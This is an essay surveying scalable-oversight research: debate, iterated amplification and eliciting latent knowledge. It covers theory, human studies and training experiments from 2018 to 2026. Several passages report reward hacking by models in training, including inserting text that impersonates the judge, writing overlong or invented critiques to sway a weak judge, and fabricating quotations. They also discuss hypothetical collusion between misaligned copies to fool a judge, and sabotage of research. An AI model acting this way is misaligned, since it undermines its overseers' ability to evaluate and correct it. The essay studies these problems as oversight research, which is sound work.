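If the judge H answers a question q alone, it can solve the problems in the class P. If one debater may offer evidence x for H to check, the answer is yes when some x makes H(q, x) accept, which covers the larger class NP. If an opponent may then reply with y, the answer is yes when some x makes H accept whatever y is, or ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). Each extra turn adds another "there exists" or "for all". Irving and colleagues showed that if the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect players can settle any problem in PSPACE, the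 class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

"AI safety via debate" uses counting primes as an example. Alice states how many primes there are below 2ⁿ. The judge can test any one number but has no time to test all of them, so Alice must also state how many primes lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes her figure for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, says which. Alice splits that half in the same way, and after n splits they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests.

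There are six primes below 16, for instance. Suppose Alice claims there are seven. If she correctly puts four of them below 8, she has to claim three between 8 and 15, where there are only two, so Bob picks the upper half. Alice can place the extra prime in 12–15, then in 14–15, and finally at 15 itself, where the judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5. This takes four splits, and a range of about a trillion numbers would take only forty.

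Irving and colleagues treated the theorem as an analogy because people, unlike H, don't follow rules perfectly. The theorem also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows which half contains the error. That assumption caused problems once people began debating real questions.

### Six pixels

The toy demonstration in the 2018 paper used handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection. The judge network identified the digit 59.4% of the time from six randomly chosen pixels and 48.2% of the time from four. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of the time with six pixels and 85.2% with four. To win on an image, the honest player had to beat all nine possible lies about it.

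The gains are large, but they are weak evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Players chose which pixels to reveal and could not misreport them, so the only possible false statement was the opening claim. The researchers decided in advance which player would be honest. The search procedure that chose both players' moves had full access to the judge network, so it could test moves on the judge before making them.

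The result also depended heavily on the rules. When the liar did not have to commit to a wrong digit at the start, the honest player's win rate with six pixels fell to 74.4%. Players could reveal only pixels that contained ink, so an honest player could not show that a stroke was missing. In most successful lies, the liar claimed that some other digit was an 8 or a 9.

Irving and colleagues also built a website where two people argued over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and each could reveal one pixel. They found it extremely difficult to lie in informal games, but left formal experiments for later.

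### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

OpenAI ran a series of debates between people over the next two years, many of them about physics problems that the judges could not solve. Dishonest debaters did well at first, partly by making ambiguous claims and changing what they meant when challenged. The researchers tightened the rules to stop this, but another problem remained, which Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described in 2020 as the problem of obfuscated arguments.

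A dishonest debater can present an argument with many steps, at least one of which is wrong, without knowing which. The honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is false and still be unable to find the mistake. If there are a hundred steps and each seems equally likely to contain the only flaw, the honest debater has to guess, and will attack a sound step 99 times out of 100. The judge then sees the dishonest debater defend that step successfully. This can't happen in the prime-counting game, because Bob can always find the wrong half.

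Changing the scoring doesn't easily solve the problem. If the honest debater loses whenever they fail to find the flaw, dishonest debaters have an incentive to produce long, tangled arguments. If the judge instead rejects every long argument in which nobody can find a flaw, the judge will also reject many correct arguments.

This was an assumption test, and its lag was about two and a half years. It needed no AI, so OpenAI didn't have to wait for better models. It mainly produced a counterexample, which shaped much of the later theory. This supports the empiricists, because people playing the game ran into a difficulty that the theorem's assumptions had ruled out. But theorists could then describe the difficulty exactly and look for a theoretical remedy.

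### Hiding the text from the judge

Many of the next tests used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. For about half of the questions, most people who had only 45 seconds to skim the passage chose a wrong answer. Alicia Parrish and colleagues (2022) gave human judges limited access to the passage and showed them arguments for two competing answers, first in a single round and then with a round of rebuttals. Neither format made the judges significantly more accurate. These assumption tests came about four years after the proposal.

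Five and a half years after debate was proposed, Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) tested it with a judge who could not see the passage. Two people who had read it argued for different answers, and the judge saw only their arguments and the short quotations they chose to reveal. The study compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues unopposed for one answer, which was correct half the time. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. Debates between copies of GPT-4 did not show the same advantage over consultancy, so the language models of 2023 still seemed to be poor debaters.

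Researchers hide the passage from the judge so that a gap in information imitates a gap in ability, but this also makes the debate a way for the judge to learn what the passage says. Every genuine quotation gives the judge new facts, and an opponent can often expose a misleading quotation by revealing the sentence after it. The judge may therefore do better because they have more evidence, without becoming any better at evaluating arguments. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that the advantage of debate weakens when the passage is visible. This matters because a person supervising a much more capable system might have all the relevant documents and still not understand them.

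Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) hid the passage from the judges and used language models as debaters. Model judges reached 76% accuracy and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without any arguments to read. Judges also became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael called studies of this kind exactly what researchers want to see in scalable oversight, because truthfulness improved as the debaters got better at winning. The study came nearly six years after the proposal and was still an assumption test, because the researchers strengthened their debaters without training them to debate.

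Later in 2024, about six years after the proposal, Zachary Kenton and others at Google DeepMind tried debate on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. In most of these tasks, the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Debate generally beat consultancy when the researchers assigned the consultant an answer at random. Compared with a judge answering alone, debate helped when the debaters could read text that the judge couldn't, but results on the other tasks were mixed.

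The comparison with consultancy may also make debate look better than it is. A consultant who has to defend a wrong answer will mislead some judges, but one who can choose an answer will often choose the right one. For this reason, Elasky and colleagues consider free choice the fairer baseline. It is also closer to the original proposal, which never required anyone to lie.

### The first attempts at training

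A debate that helps a judge today could stop helping once training has taught the debaters what that judge finds convincing.

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes an early training experiment, five and a half years after the proposal. Models based on Claude 2 argued about QuALITY passages hidden from the judge. Each wrote one argument without seeing the other's, because models in earlier Anthropic work had failed to engage with their opponents. Training rewarded an argument according to how strongly the judge favoured its answer. After 50 training steps, the judge's accuracy on 500 unseen questions had risen from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%.

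However, Radhakrishnan was also training the judge to predict the correct answers, so not all of the gain can be credited to the debaters. Judges did not become clearly more accurate as the debaters got stronger, and they were much less accurate when the debater arguing for the wrong answer was the stronger one. The experiment was therefore a partial training test, and Radhakrishnan described its setting as simple and constrained.

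In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) also kept the passage hidden. They first trained a judge, then trained the debaters with a version of direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a model to favour responses that did better in a comparison. Judges became more accurate when the debaters had been trained to win. Arnesen and colleagues describe this as the first demonstration of its kind. It came a little over six years after the 2018 proposal. The debaters still argued for assigned sides and defended the wrong answer half the time. The experiment could therefore show that their arguments had become more informative, but not that debate trains a model to give better answers.

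In 2026, Wells and colleagues let a model propose its own solutions to mathematics problems while another copy criticised them and a weaker model judged. The solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with harsh and unfounded criticism, and the judge rejected a growing number of correct solutions. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, add that the model could solve most of these problems from the start. They think this is why Wells and colleagues restricted how long the model could reason.

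### The August 2026 experiment

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind used harder problems and more capable models to test whether debate reduces reward hacking in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), where a model supplies the judgments used for training. They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash and used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge, which they left unchanged. On its own, the judge solved about 67% of the test problems. The model in training began slightly below that level and soon passed it, so the judge was weaker than the model it supervised for most of the experiment.

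In the RLAIF baseline, a player called Alice writes a solution and the judge gives eight separate verdicts on whether her final answer is correct. Alice's reward is the fraction of verdicts in her favour. In the debate version, a second player called Bob criticises the solution before the judge decides. If Alice's reward is r, Bob receives 1 − r, before any penalties for breaking the rules on length or format. The same model plays both parts and learns from both. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress, except in one comparison run that rewarded Alice directly for correct answers.

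In the baseline, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy rose, peaked and then fell. She learned to insert text impersonating the judge or Bob, and by 30% of the way through training she did so in about 90% of her solutions. She also used authoritative language and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

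With debate, Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for training on verified answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the other two. Its gain over the baseline was small, about two percentage points, and Kenton and colleagues consider it less important than accuracy staying near its peak as training continued. On a task without known answers, nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked and stop training there.

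The judge also remained useful for longer. Kenton and colleagues measured this with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which combines the judge's correct and incorrect verdicts on both right and wrong solutions. It equals 1 when every verdict is right and is around 0 when the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. A judge that approves everything can score high on accuracy if most solutions are correct, but it can't score high on this coefficient. The coefficient fell steadily in the baseline and stayed stable for much longer with debate.

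These results depended on limiting the length of Bob's criticism. In early experiments without a limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques, and the judge sided with him on almost every problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a companion post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, report that Alice's accuracy then collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all prevented this. Kenton and colleagues think that with current models and protocols, debaters will hack the judge unless researchers restrict them. But a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain, and nobody yet knows whether a limit that works for these models would work for stronger ones.

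Even with the limit, Bob fell well short of honest debate. He pointed out steps that Alice had skipped, but he also quibbled over the wording of problems. Early in training he often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end he rarely did. Training produced the same behaviour whether his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions or to make the best case against them. With a deliberately weakened judge, Bob invented quotations and claimed that Alice had misread the question.

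Brown-Cohen and Kenton keep only Alice's first answer after training, and they don't regard Bob's dishonesty as a failure in itself. They compare him to a lawyer whose job is to argue one side as forcefully as possible. Their aim is more modest than the 2018 hope that both debaters would end up trying to tell the truth. It's doubtful that Bob was even a good lawyer, since Brown-Cohen and Kenton found a lot of capital letters and talk of "catastrophic" flaws in his critiques.

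Another experiment raises a harder question about the central claim. Kenton and colleagues separately trained Bob to say whether Alice was right, using the correct answers, and he learned to do so reasonably well. When they instead rewarded him for convincing the judge of the truth, he improved only slowly. Recognizing a wrong answer may be much easier than convincing a weak judge that it is wrong. The judge may also have been too hard to sway, or its verdicts too noisy for Bob to learn from.

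In one variation, which used the weakened judge, giving Alice a turn to reply to Bob made the judge more reliable and Alice more accurate. In another, a critic that did not learn alongside Alice produced results no better than the baseline. However, Gould and colleagues (2026), who imitated training by generating several responses and keeping the best, found that a critic helped but optimising it added little. It is therefore still unclear whether the opponent needs training, although the original case for debate relied heavily on self-play.

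The evidence that debate has the higher peak accuracy is also weaker than the reported 99.87% probability implies. Kenton and colleagues pooled only four debate runs, three baseline runs and one run with verified answers. They acknowledge that their method inflates the probability by treating repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. Debate also took more training to reach its peak, partly because only half of the training went into Alice's solutions.

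This was still a proper training test, eight years and three months after the proposal, but it does not validate debate. The test used competition mathematics, which has definite answers. Researchers most need debate for work such as open-ended research, where even careful judges may disagree about what counts as a good answer. The judge and the debaters also came from the same family of models, so the gap between them may be very different from the gap between a person and a superhuman system.

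### People and weaker models as judges

Kenton and colleagues expect developers to use one generation of models to judge the next, with people designing the rules and auditing the results. The original proposal had a human judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of judge in October 2026. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, and no text was hidden from the judges. The researchers recruited the human judges so that about half began with a false belief about the general topic.

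The study collected 507 human judgments across five conditions. In the condition closest to ordinary debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. In the consultancy condition, accuracy was roughly unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. When several people's verdicts were combined by a vote that gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy went from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion among the judges after the debate did not improve accuracy.

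The improvement after debate was statistically significant, but the judges started from a low baseline. Guessing on these two-option questions would be right half the time. Judges in the debate condition began well below 50% accuracy, about ten points behind those in the consultancy condition, and ended less than eight points above 50%. Those who began with false beliefs had plenty of room to improve. The result suggests that debate can correct mistaken beliefs, but a judge who is right 58% of the time would still supply a very noisy training signal.

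Model judges gave mixed results. Without induced beliefs, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not statistically significant. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models probably knew many of the facts already and had little to learn from a debate. When Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief, hearing a debate made it slightly less accurate.

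In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues reported more encouraging results for model judges, but they also found that debate works only under certain conditions. They asked weaker models to judge whether a stronger model's solutions to coding and logic problems were correct. A critic could agree or disagree with each solution, and the judge could see the whole problem. Elasky and colleagues scored the judges on how well they identified both correct and incorrect solutions. Judges scored 7 to 16 percentage points higher with debate than with consultancy for three of five model pairs, including Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 as its judge. Debate made no significant difference for the other two.

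Where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two unsuccessful pairs, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of verifying it. Most of the gain came from judges approving fewer wrong answers, which is valuable in training because approving a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat the mistake.

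These conditions may explain some of the difference between the two studies. A judge can work through code or compare a logic puzzle with its examples, but it can't check a historical claim about supersonic aircraft just by reading a debate about it. If a model judge already knows the facts, the debaters may have no useful advantage. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may help most when the gap between debater and judge is neither very small nor very large, but they did not vary it directly.

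Elasky and colleagues are cautious too, since five pairs of models are too few to separate the critic's advantage from general ability. In a later version of their results, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), they added mathematics problems and described the condition as a minimum level of judge capability. Their critic could also agree with the solution, so the procedure resembles a second opinion as much as a debate.

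Neither study trained the debaters. In the August experiment, the main benefit of debate appeared during training, when the baseline judge became less reliable while the judge in the debate version stayed reliable. A single test of judges before training could miss that benefit. It could also miss that a judge who does well at first will fail once the critic has learned its weaknesses.

### Repairs to the theory

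While these experiments were under way, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras worked on two weaknesses in the original theorem. It allowed the debaters unlimited computing power, so an honest debater might need an impossible amount of computation to defend a true answer. In doubly-efficient debate, which they introduced in 2023, an honest debater can win in polynomial time, even against a dishonest one with exponentially more time. The judge does much less work than either. The 2018 procedure for checking a simulation also worked only when each step had a single possible result, and they extended the method to processes that involve chance.

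Obfuscated arguments, where the honest debater doesn't know which step is wrong, were still a problem. Prover–estimator debate (2025) removes the need to find the wrong step. A prover breaks a claim into smaller claims, and an estimator assigns each a probability of being true. The prover then chooses an estimate to dispute and says whether it is too high or too low, and the game continues with that smaller claim.

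The estimator can give each of a hundred suspicious steps a 99% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the chance that all hundred are right is about 37%, so the estimator can doubt the conclusion without identifying a mistake. To win, the prover has to show that a particular estimate is wrong, which is hard without knowing where the flaw is.

The proof requires the argument to be stable, meaning that very small changes in these probabilities must not completely change the conclusion. Some true claims may have no stable argument that the players can find. Guan and Hou, in *When Debate Fails*, used reinforcement learning to test the protocol with language models on long reading tasks. They tried to match the rewards to the theory's assumptions, but still report misaligned incentives. This repair came about seven years after the original proposal, and it has been tested far less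 than the simpler game.

### What a safety case would still need

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025, Marie Buhl and colleagues sketched one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. Developers would train the system with debate and keep training it during use. The argument depends on four claims: the system has become good at debating, good debating implies that it is mostly honest, it stays honest during use, and the company can tolerate occasional mistakes.

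The August 2026 experiment provides some evidence on the first point. Successive versions of Alice and Bob eventually stopped gaining much against each other, and Kenton and colleagues saw no clear sign of the cycles that Irving and colleagues had feared. But this stability doesn't prove that the players had found the best strategies. Alice's accuracy levelled off below what training on verified answers achieved, and Bob's separate training showed that the model could recognise errors better than his critiques suggested. A safety case would also have to rule out a model that deliberately avoids certain strategies during training, since training can't reward behaviour that never occurs.

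The step from good debating to honesty has weaker support. It requires a solution to obfuscated arguments that works with real models, and judges whose mistakes don't consistently favour one side. Bob's success with long critiques is an example of judges' mistakes favouring one side. Voudouris and colleagues (2026) argue that dishonest debaters could win by exploiting such systematic errors, and suggest using panels of varied judges. Carro and colleagues found some support for this among models, where discussion improved the accuracy of varied panels of seven but not of panels of copies of one model.

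There is even less evidence that honesty would last outside training. Kenton and colleagues instructed Alice to give wrong answers and found that debate training overcame the instruction, but they call this a relatively mild test because a model following an unwanted instruction is different from one that has learned to deceive. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that debate gives an accurate signal only if both players are trying to win. Two copies of an already misaligned model could agree to fool the judge, so debate training has to begin before the model is misaligned enough to do that.

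## Iterated amplification, from toy tasks in 2018 to partial tests on language models

Iterated amplification has still not had a proper training test. Its main paper came out five months after the debate paper, and debate had such a test after eight years. Researchers have tested most of iterated amplification's parts separately, but nobody has published a run of the whole loop on a capable model with a person, or a weaker model standing in for one, splitting the questions. This is partly because Christiano, who invented the method, found an objection to it before the experiments got far.

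### How the loop works

The method needs a person, H, and a model, X. Christiano and colleagues write Amplifyᴴ(X) for the team made up of H and several copies of X. One pass through the loop goes like this:

1. H receives a question Q and thinks of a subquestion that would help.
2. A copy of X answers it. H asks a fixed number of further subquestions, and can use earlier answers in choosing them.
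3. H answers Q in the light of the subanswers.
4. The researchers train X to give that answer to Q directly, without the subquestions.

X is now slightly better, so the team is too, and the loop starts again.

Suppose each of eight lockers contains a slip with the number of another locker. Starting from locker 1, the slips lead to 5, 2, 7, 3, 8, 4, 6 and back to 1. The task is to find which locker someone reaches after a given number of steps. H may open only two lockers per question, while X receives all the slips at once but hasn't yet learned to use them.

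In the first round, H has to find the locker two steps from locker 1. X would only guess, so H opens locker 1, finds a 5, opens locker 5 and answers 2. After training on many such answers, X can do two-step questions alone. In the second round, H has to find the locker four steps from locker 1. H asks one copy of X for the locker two steps from 1, which is 2, and another for the locker two steps from 2, which is 3. H gives the correct answer, 3, and X learns to do four-step questions. The third round covers eight steps, and by the fifth X can do 32, though H never combines more than two answers at a time.

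Mistakes can build up in the same way. If X gets 98% of two-step questions right and its errors are independent, the team gets about 96% of four-step questions right. If X copied the team's answers exactly and nothing else changed, accuracy would fall to about 72% on 32-step questions. X therefore has to become very reliable on easy questions before it learns from harder ones.

H also supplies the goal. A computer could check the answer to the locker puzzle, but amplification is meant for questions where no such check exists, such as which of two transit system designs is better. H might ask copies of X about each design's cost, usefulness and risks, then decide how much each factor matters. Christiano and colleagues wanted X to learn these value judgments while learning the task. In their account, the objective exists only in how the person coordinates the copies, so a version of the loop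 without a person needs another source for its objective.

### The October 2018 experiments

Christiano had sketched the idea in blog posts of 21 December 2014 and 29 January 2016. By 2017, when he wrote *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, he thought some experiments were already possible. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, improved by searching through possible moves and training its network to predict the search's choices. This is also a loop of amplification and imitation. Christiano suggested that researchers could test candidate alignment techniques directly in it, although in Go the rules determine who has won.

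The 2018 paper removed that external score. The locker puzzle is a small version of one of its five tasks, in which a network had to follow up to 63 steps through an arrangement of 64 items. Other tasks included finding the shortest route through a network of 64 points and finding the value of a variable defined in terms of other variables. A hand-written algorithm took the place of H. To call on it less often, the researchers trained a second network to imitate how it chose subquestions and combined the answers. They began with small puzzles and increased the size whenever X could predict at least 85% of the team's answers.

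X learned all five tasks almost as fast as a network trained on the correct answers. It used about twice as much computation per question, but needed only 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrated decompositions per task from the stand-in for H, whereas ordinary supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers. Having a human expert demonstrate that many decompositions would be expensive but feasible, while collecting tens of millions of answers from one would not be feasible.

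The saving is real, but the setup made the problem easier than a real task would be. When H asked for a basic fact, such as the number in a particular locker, it received the correct answer instead of X's guess. The researchers also started with a collection of questions that covered every subquestion H would need, which someone would have to construct for a real task. Most importantly, they already knew how to split each puzzle, so, as they acknowledged, the experiments "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks".

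They nevertheless thought people probably could. The collaboration doesn't have to be efficient, they argued, because a team that does even 10% better than a single copy still gives X something to learn from. Human organisations often outperform individuals despite office politics and conflicting interests, which copies of X would not have. This is a reasonable argument for expecting some improvement in the first few rounds, but a weaker one for expecting the improvements to continue, since a team can be better than its members and still reach a limit.

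The 2018 network also learned by prediction, the version of the loop that Christiano had found less promising. In his January 2016 post, he guessed that a system that predicts what the assisted person would say probably couldn't match the full ability of the underlying AI, while one that maximises the person's approval probably could. Christiano and colleagues expected many important applications to use a learned reward instead of prediction, but left that for later.

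### Can people work on a problem they never see whole?

Studying whether people can split up real problems doesn't require AI. Ought, a nonprofit research organisation, began doing so at about the time the paper appeared, under the name factored cognition. The hypothesis is that people can solve hard problems by dividing them into small tasks, each done by someone who sees little or nothing of the rest. In one kind of experiment, programmers took short turns at a problem and left notes for the next person. Ought later moved from having participants produce answers to having them evaluate answers, by checking an argument one step at a time without reading all of it.

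Ought's experiments were an assumption test with almost no validation lag, because people played both the human expert H and the copies of the model X, so there was no model to train. They tested whether people could solve a problem by splitting it into parts, which the 2018 paper had left out. The experiments didn't settle the question, because a failure could mean that the problem can't be split, or only that these participants hadn't learned how to split it. Gathering enough skilled people to tell the difference is slow and expensive. Ought then turned to building research tools with language models.

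### Summarising books

In November 2018, researchers at DeepMind proposed recursive reward modelling, a close relative of amplification. In this method, the assistants help a person evaluate answers rather than produce them. People first train models on easy tasks using ordinary human feedback. They then use those models to help judge performance on a harder task, train a new model on a reward learned from the assisted judgments, and repeat.

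Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI, including Christiano, tried something of this kind in September 2021 by training versions of GPT-3 to summarise novels. A program cut each book into sections, and the model summarised each section, then summarised the summaries until one remained. People wrote example summaries and compared pairs of the model's attempts. To judge a summary of a long stretch of the book, they read the model's summaries of its parts instead of the original text, so they could give feedback in minutes on material that takes hours to read.

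Wu and colleagues asked people to read 40 books published in 2020, too recent to be in the training data, and rate the model's summaries out of seven. The best model scored six, about as good as an average human summary, roughly 5% of the time, and five roughly 15% of the time. Its summaries often read like a list of events. The researchers found it difficult to continue reinforcement learning at the higher levels, where the model had to combine the pieces. They also noted that dividing a book into pieces can permanently lose information. In a detective story, a detail in chapter two may not look important until the last chapter, after the model has already left it out of the summary.

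This partial training test came almost three years after the amplification paper. It used a capable model for its time, real human feedback and judges who relied on the model's earlier work. But the program always split the book the same way, so nobody had to think of useful subquestions. People could also do the task better than the model. The results therefore show that people can supervise a long task by judging its parts, but give little evidence about whether the process can train a model to outperform the people supervising it.

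### Critiques and hand-built decompositions

William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI tested another part of iterated amplification on its own in June 2022. They trained language models on human-written examples to criticize summaries. Human evaluators who saw these criticisms found about 50% more flaws. The criticisms also helped with summaries that people had written to mislead. Larger models wrote more useful criticisms and could use them to improve their own summaries.

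This is good evidence that a model can help a person judge another model's work, but it covers only one step. The researchers did not train models to criticise the criticisms, as a recursive scheme would eventually require, or use the assisted judgments to train a stronger model for another round. One of their measurements also suggested that even large models detected some flaws that they could not, or at least did not, put into words. A person who relies on the model's answers to subquestions would not learn about those flaws.

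Justin Reppert and colleagues at Ought returned to decomposition in January 2023. A researcher wrote a program that broke a question about a scientific paper into smaller steps for a language model. The researcher then looked for the steps that went wrong and split those further. Accuracy rose from 25% to 65% on describing the placebo used in a medical trial, from 53% to 70% on judging whether participants had kept to their treatment, and from 38% to 69% on a set of questions about papers on language processing.

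These gains are much larger than the 10% that Christiano and colleagues considered sufficient, and people really do these tasks. However, the baselines were less decomposed programs, and part of the improvement came from other changes, such as giving the model more context. A person also tuned each program to one type of question, using known answers to measure progress. In amplification, H has to split a new question without knowing the answer. Reppert and colleagues also did not train the model on the improved answers, so they never completed a round of the loop. Four years and three months after the main paper, this was still an assumption test.

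### Amplification without the person

The nearest thing to a complete run has come from Deep Cogito, a company that builds language models. *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025) describes how the company trained five models, with between 3 billion and 70 billion parameters, by "Iterated Distillation and Amplification", another name for the method. Each model uses extra computation to find a better answer to a problem, and the company then trains it to reach that answer with less computation. According to Deep Cogito, its 70-billion-parameter model outperformed Llama 3.3, a Meta model of the same size. By July 2025, the company had extended the work to a model of 671 billion parameters, according to *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025).

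Deep Cogito calls this an alignment strategy, but its amplification step consists of techniques such as reasoning at length, checking answers and sampling several responses. It keeps the repeated amplification and imitation but describes no person who splits questions or combines the results, the role that was supposed to supply the goal in the 2018 account. Every result it reports measures capability. These results are some evidence, from a company describing its own product, that repeated amplification and imitation can make language models more capable. The benchmarks don't measure whether such a model would also absorb a supervisor's judgment.

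*LADDER* (2025) is further from the original. It describes a model that teaches itself, without human supervision, by turning hard problems into easier ones and practising on those. A further round of practice during the test raised its score on a university integration contest from 73% to 90%. But the method depends on checking each answer automatically, which is easy for an integral, whereas amplification was an attempt to do without such a check.

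*Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) also proposes replacing the person who splits up the task, but for a different reason. It argues that human decomposition is hard to scale to complex tasks, and cites evidence that reasoning models can learn to produce subtasks simple enough for a human-level AI. Using a model would remove this bottleneck, but a powerful model would then decide which questions its supervisors see. It could split a task misleadingly, so that the conclusion is wrong even though every subanswer is correct.

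Amplification has therefore waited eight years since October 2018, and more than ten since the January 2016 post, for a training test of the complete loop on a capable model. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) still lists amplification among the proposed methods, but the earlier experiments it compares its own approach to are all on debate.

### The objection that came first

Criticism came before any of these results. In March 2018, seven months before the main paper, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, wrote *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, which MIRI (2018) put on its blog that May. He complained that too much of the scheme was left open. Christiano could answer each difficulty he raised, but each answer seemed to make another difficulty worse, and Yudkowsky could see no single concrete version in which everything worked at once. A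 commenter on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* had a related worry about safety during the imitation step, and thought it the hardest problem because a network trained to copy good answers may learn something else along with them. The 2018 experiments did not test for this, since they measured only whether the answers were right.

Christiano's own objection concerned knowledge that can't be divided up. By 2016, people had asked him how someone who speaks only English could use amplification to translate from another language. Suppose a model learns the language from millions of pages of text. H could ask one copy to report what the first half of the pages shows, ask another to do the same for the second half, and then combine the reports. But each report would have to include everything its half teaches about every word and construction. As Christiano explained in the comments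 on *My research methodology*, such intermediate results are too large for the model to memorise and take too much computation to work out again for each question. Ordinary training avoids the problem because it adjusts the network to all the text without producing a report that a person could use.

In 2016 Christiano thought that this learning might happen inside the tree of questions, and that the main difficulty would be keeping it aligned. He later came to think that amplification could at best supply good starting assumptions, and that something else would have to update them on the evidence. OpenAI's human debates had also revealed the problem of obfuscated arguments, which made him even more doubtful about very large trees. If one of a hundred plausible subanswers is wrong and nobody knows which, H faces much the same problem as the honest debater.

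In June 2020, *Inaccessible Information* (Christiano, 2020) presented the general version, dividing what a model knows into accessible and inaccessible information. Information is accessible if people can check it, or if a model trained on things they can check would also report it correctly. What Alice will say next is accessible because people can wait and see, but what she is thinking may not be. A model could represent her thoughts in detail to predict her words, yet have no tendency to describe those thoughts truthfully when asked.

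An AI that couldn't use such knowledge, and was limited to what people can check, would lose to its rivals. Christiano compares it to a company that makes every decision by testing its effect on numbers that are easy to measure. The company's code would become impossible to maintain and it would use up its customers' goodwill, because the tests measure neither. But if people rely on the inaccessible knowledge, they need a way to get honest reports of it. Splitting the question doesn't provide one when the knowledge is an intuition built up over long training, like a sense of which tower of cards is about to fall. Christiano concluded that amplification and debate were unlikely to be enough on their own.

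Christiano had already decided by early 2018 that amplification needed new ingredients. When Wei Dai asked about the timing of the 2020 post, Christiano said it covered much the same hard cases as a piece from a year and a half before, and was meant to explain his view more clearly. He moved on to imitative generalization, and then to ELK. The main paper's optimism about decomposition may be consistent with his change of mind, since many useful tasks may break down well into parts even if some kinds of knowledge never do.

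### Did the criticism save effort?

If Christiano is right, the argument saved researchers a good deal of work. The failure he describes happens when a model knows important things that its supervisors can't recover by asking questions. A network that solves locker puzzles has no such knowledge, and neither, for the most part, did the model that summarised novels, so both experiments could have gone perfectly without revealing the problem. A laboratory might have spent years perfecting amplification on models like these and still not have solved it. The argument, which took one person's time and some long discussions, identified the problem and gave researchers something more precise to work on.

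It is less clear that the argument justified leaving the loop untested, and Christiano didn't claim that it did. In the same 2020 post, he called amplification "by far our best concrete alignment strategy to scale up" and saw big advantages in starting. He also said that his return to theory did not reflect a judgment about whether the algorithms were ready for applied work. Geoffrey Irving, who worked with him at OpenAI, was never as worried. Christiano thought this was partly because Irving wanted a method that worked well enough in practice, while he wanted one that would survive the worst case. An objection can show that a method fails in the worst case without giving much reason to doubt that it would work in practice.

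Criticism on paper gives strong reasons to doubt that amplification alone would keep working however capable models become, which was its claim to durability. Only experiments could show how far it would get before it failed, and it might get quite far on work such as reviewing code or checking a long report. The criticism only partly explains the missing experiments. Christiano also spent several of these years on applied work, Ought found human experiments slow, and developers found they could get large gains in capability from the loop without a person in it.

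A fairer test now looks feasible because models can play all the parts. A weaker model could stand in for the person, as in the August 2026 debate experiment, on problems it can't solve alone but whose answers the researchers know. It would split each problem among copies of a stronger model, and the researchers would train the stronger model on the combined answers for several rounds. The point at which accuracy stopped rising would give a first measure, which Christiano's argument doesn't provide, of how much of a capable model's knowledge can't be reached through subquestions.

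## Eliciting latent knowledge, from a problem stated in 2021 to benchmarks and probes

Christiano lost confidence in amplification because a model can know things that no series of subquestions brings out. The ELK report of December 2021 is about eliciting that knowledge directly. Researchers published a related experiment within about a year, and several benchmarks followed. That wait was far shorter than the one between the debate proposal and the first models trained to debate. But these tests use facts that the researchers could look up, and the hard part of ELK is eliciting what a model knows about facts that people cannot check.

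### Two reporters with the same training score

The AI guarding the diamond runs a building called the SmartVault, and the part of the AI that forecasts the camera's view is called the predictor. As in Christiano's example of plain human feedback, people can judge a complicated plan only by its predicted video, so they may approve a plan that hides a theft.

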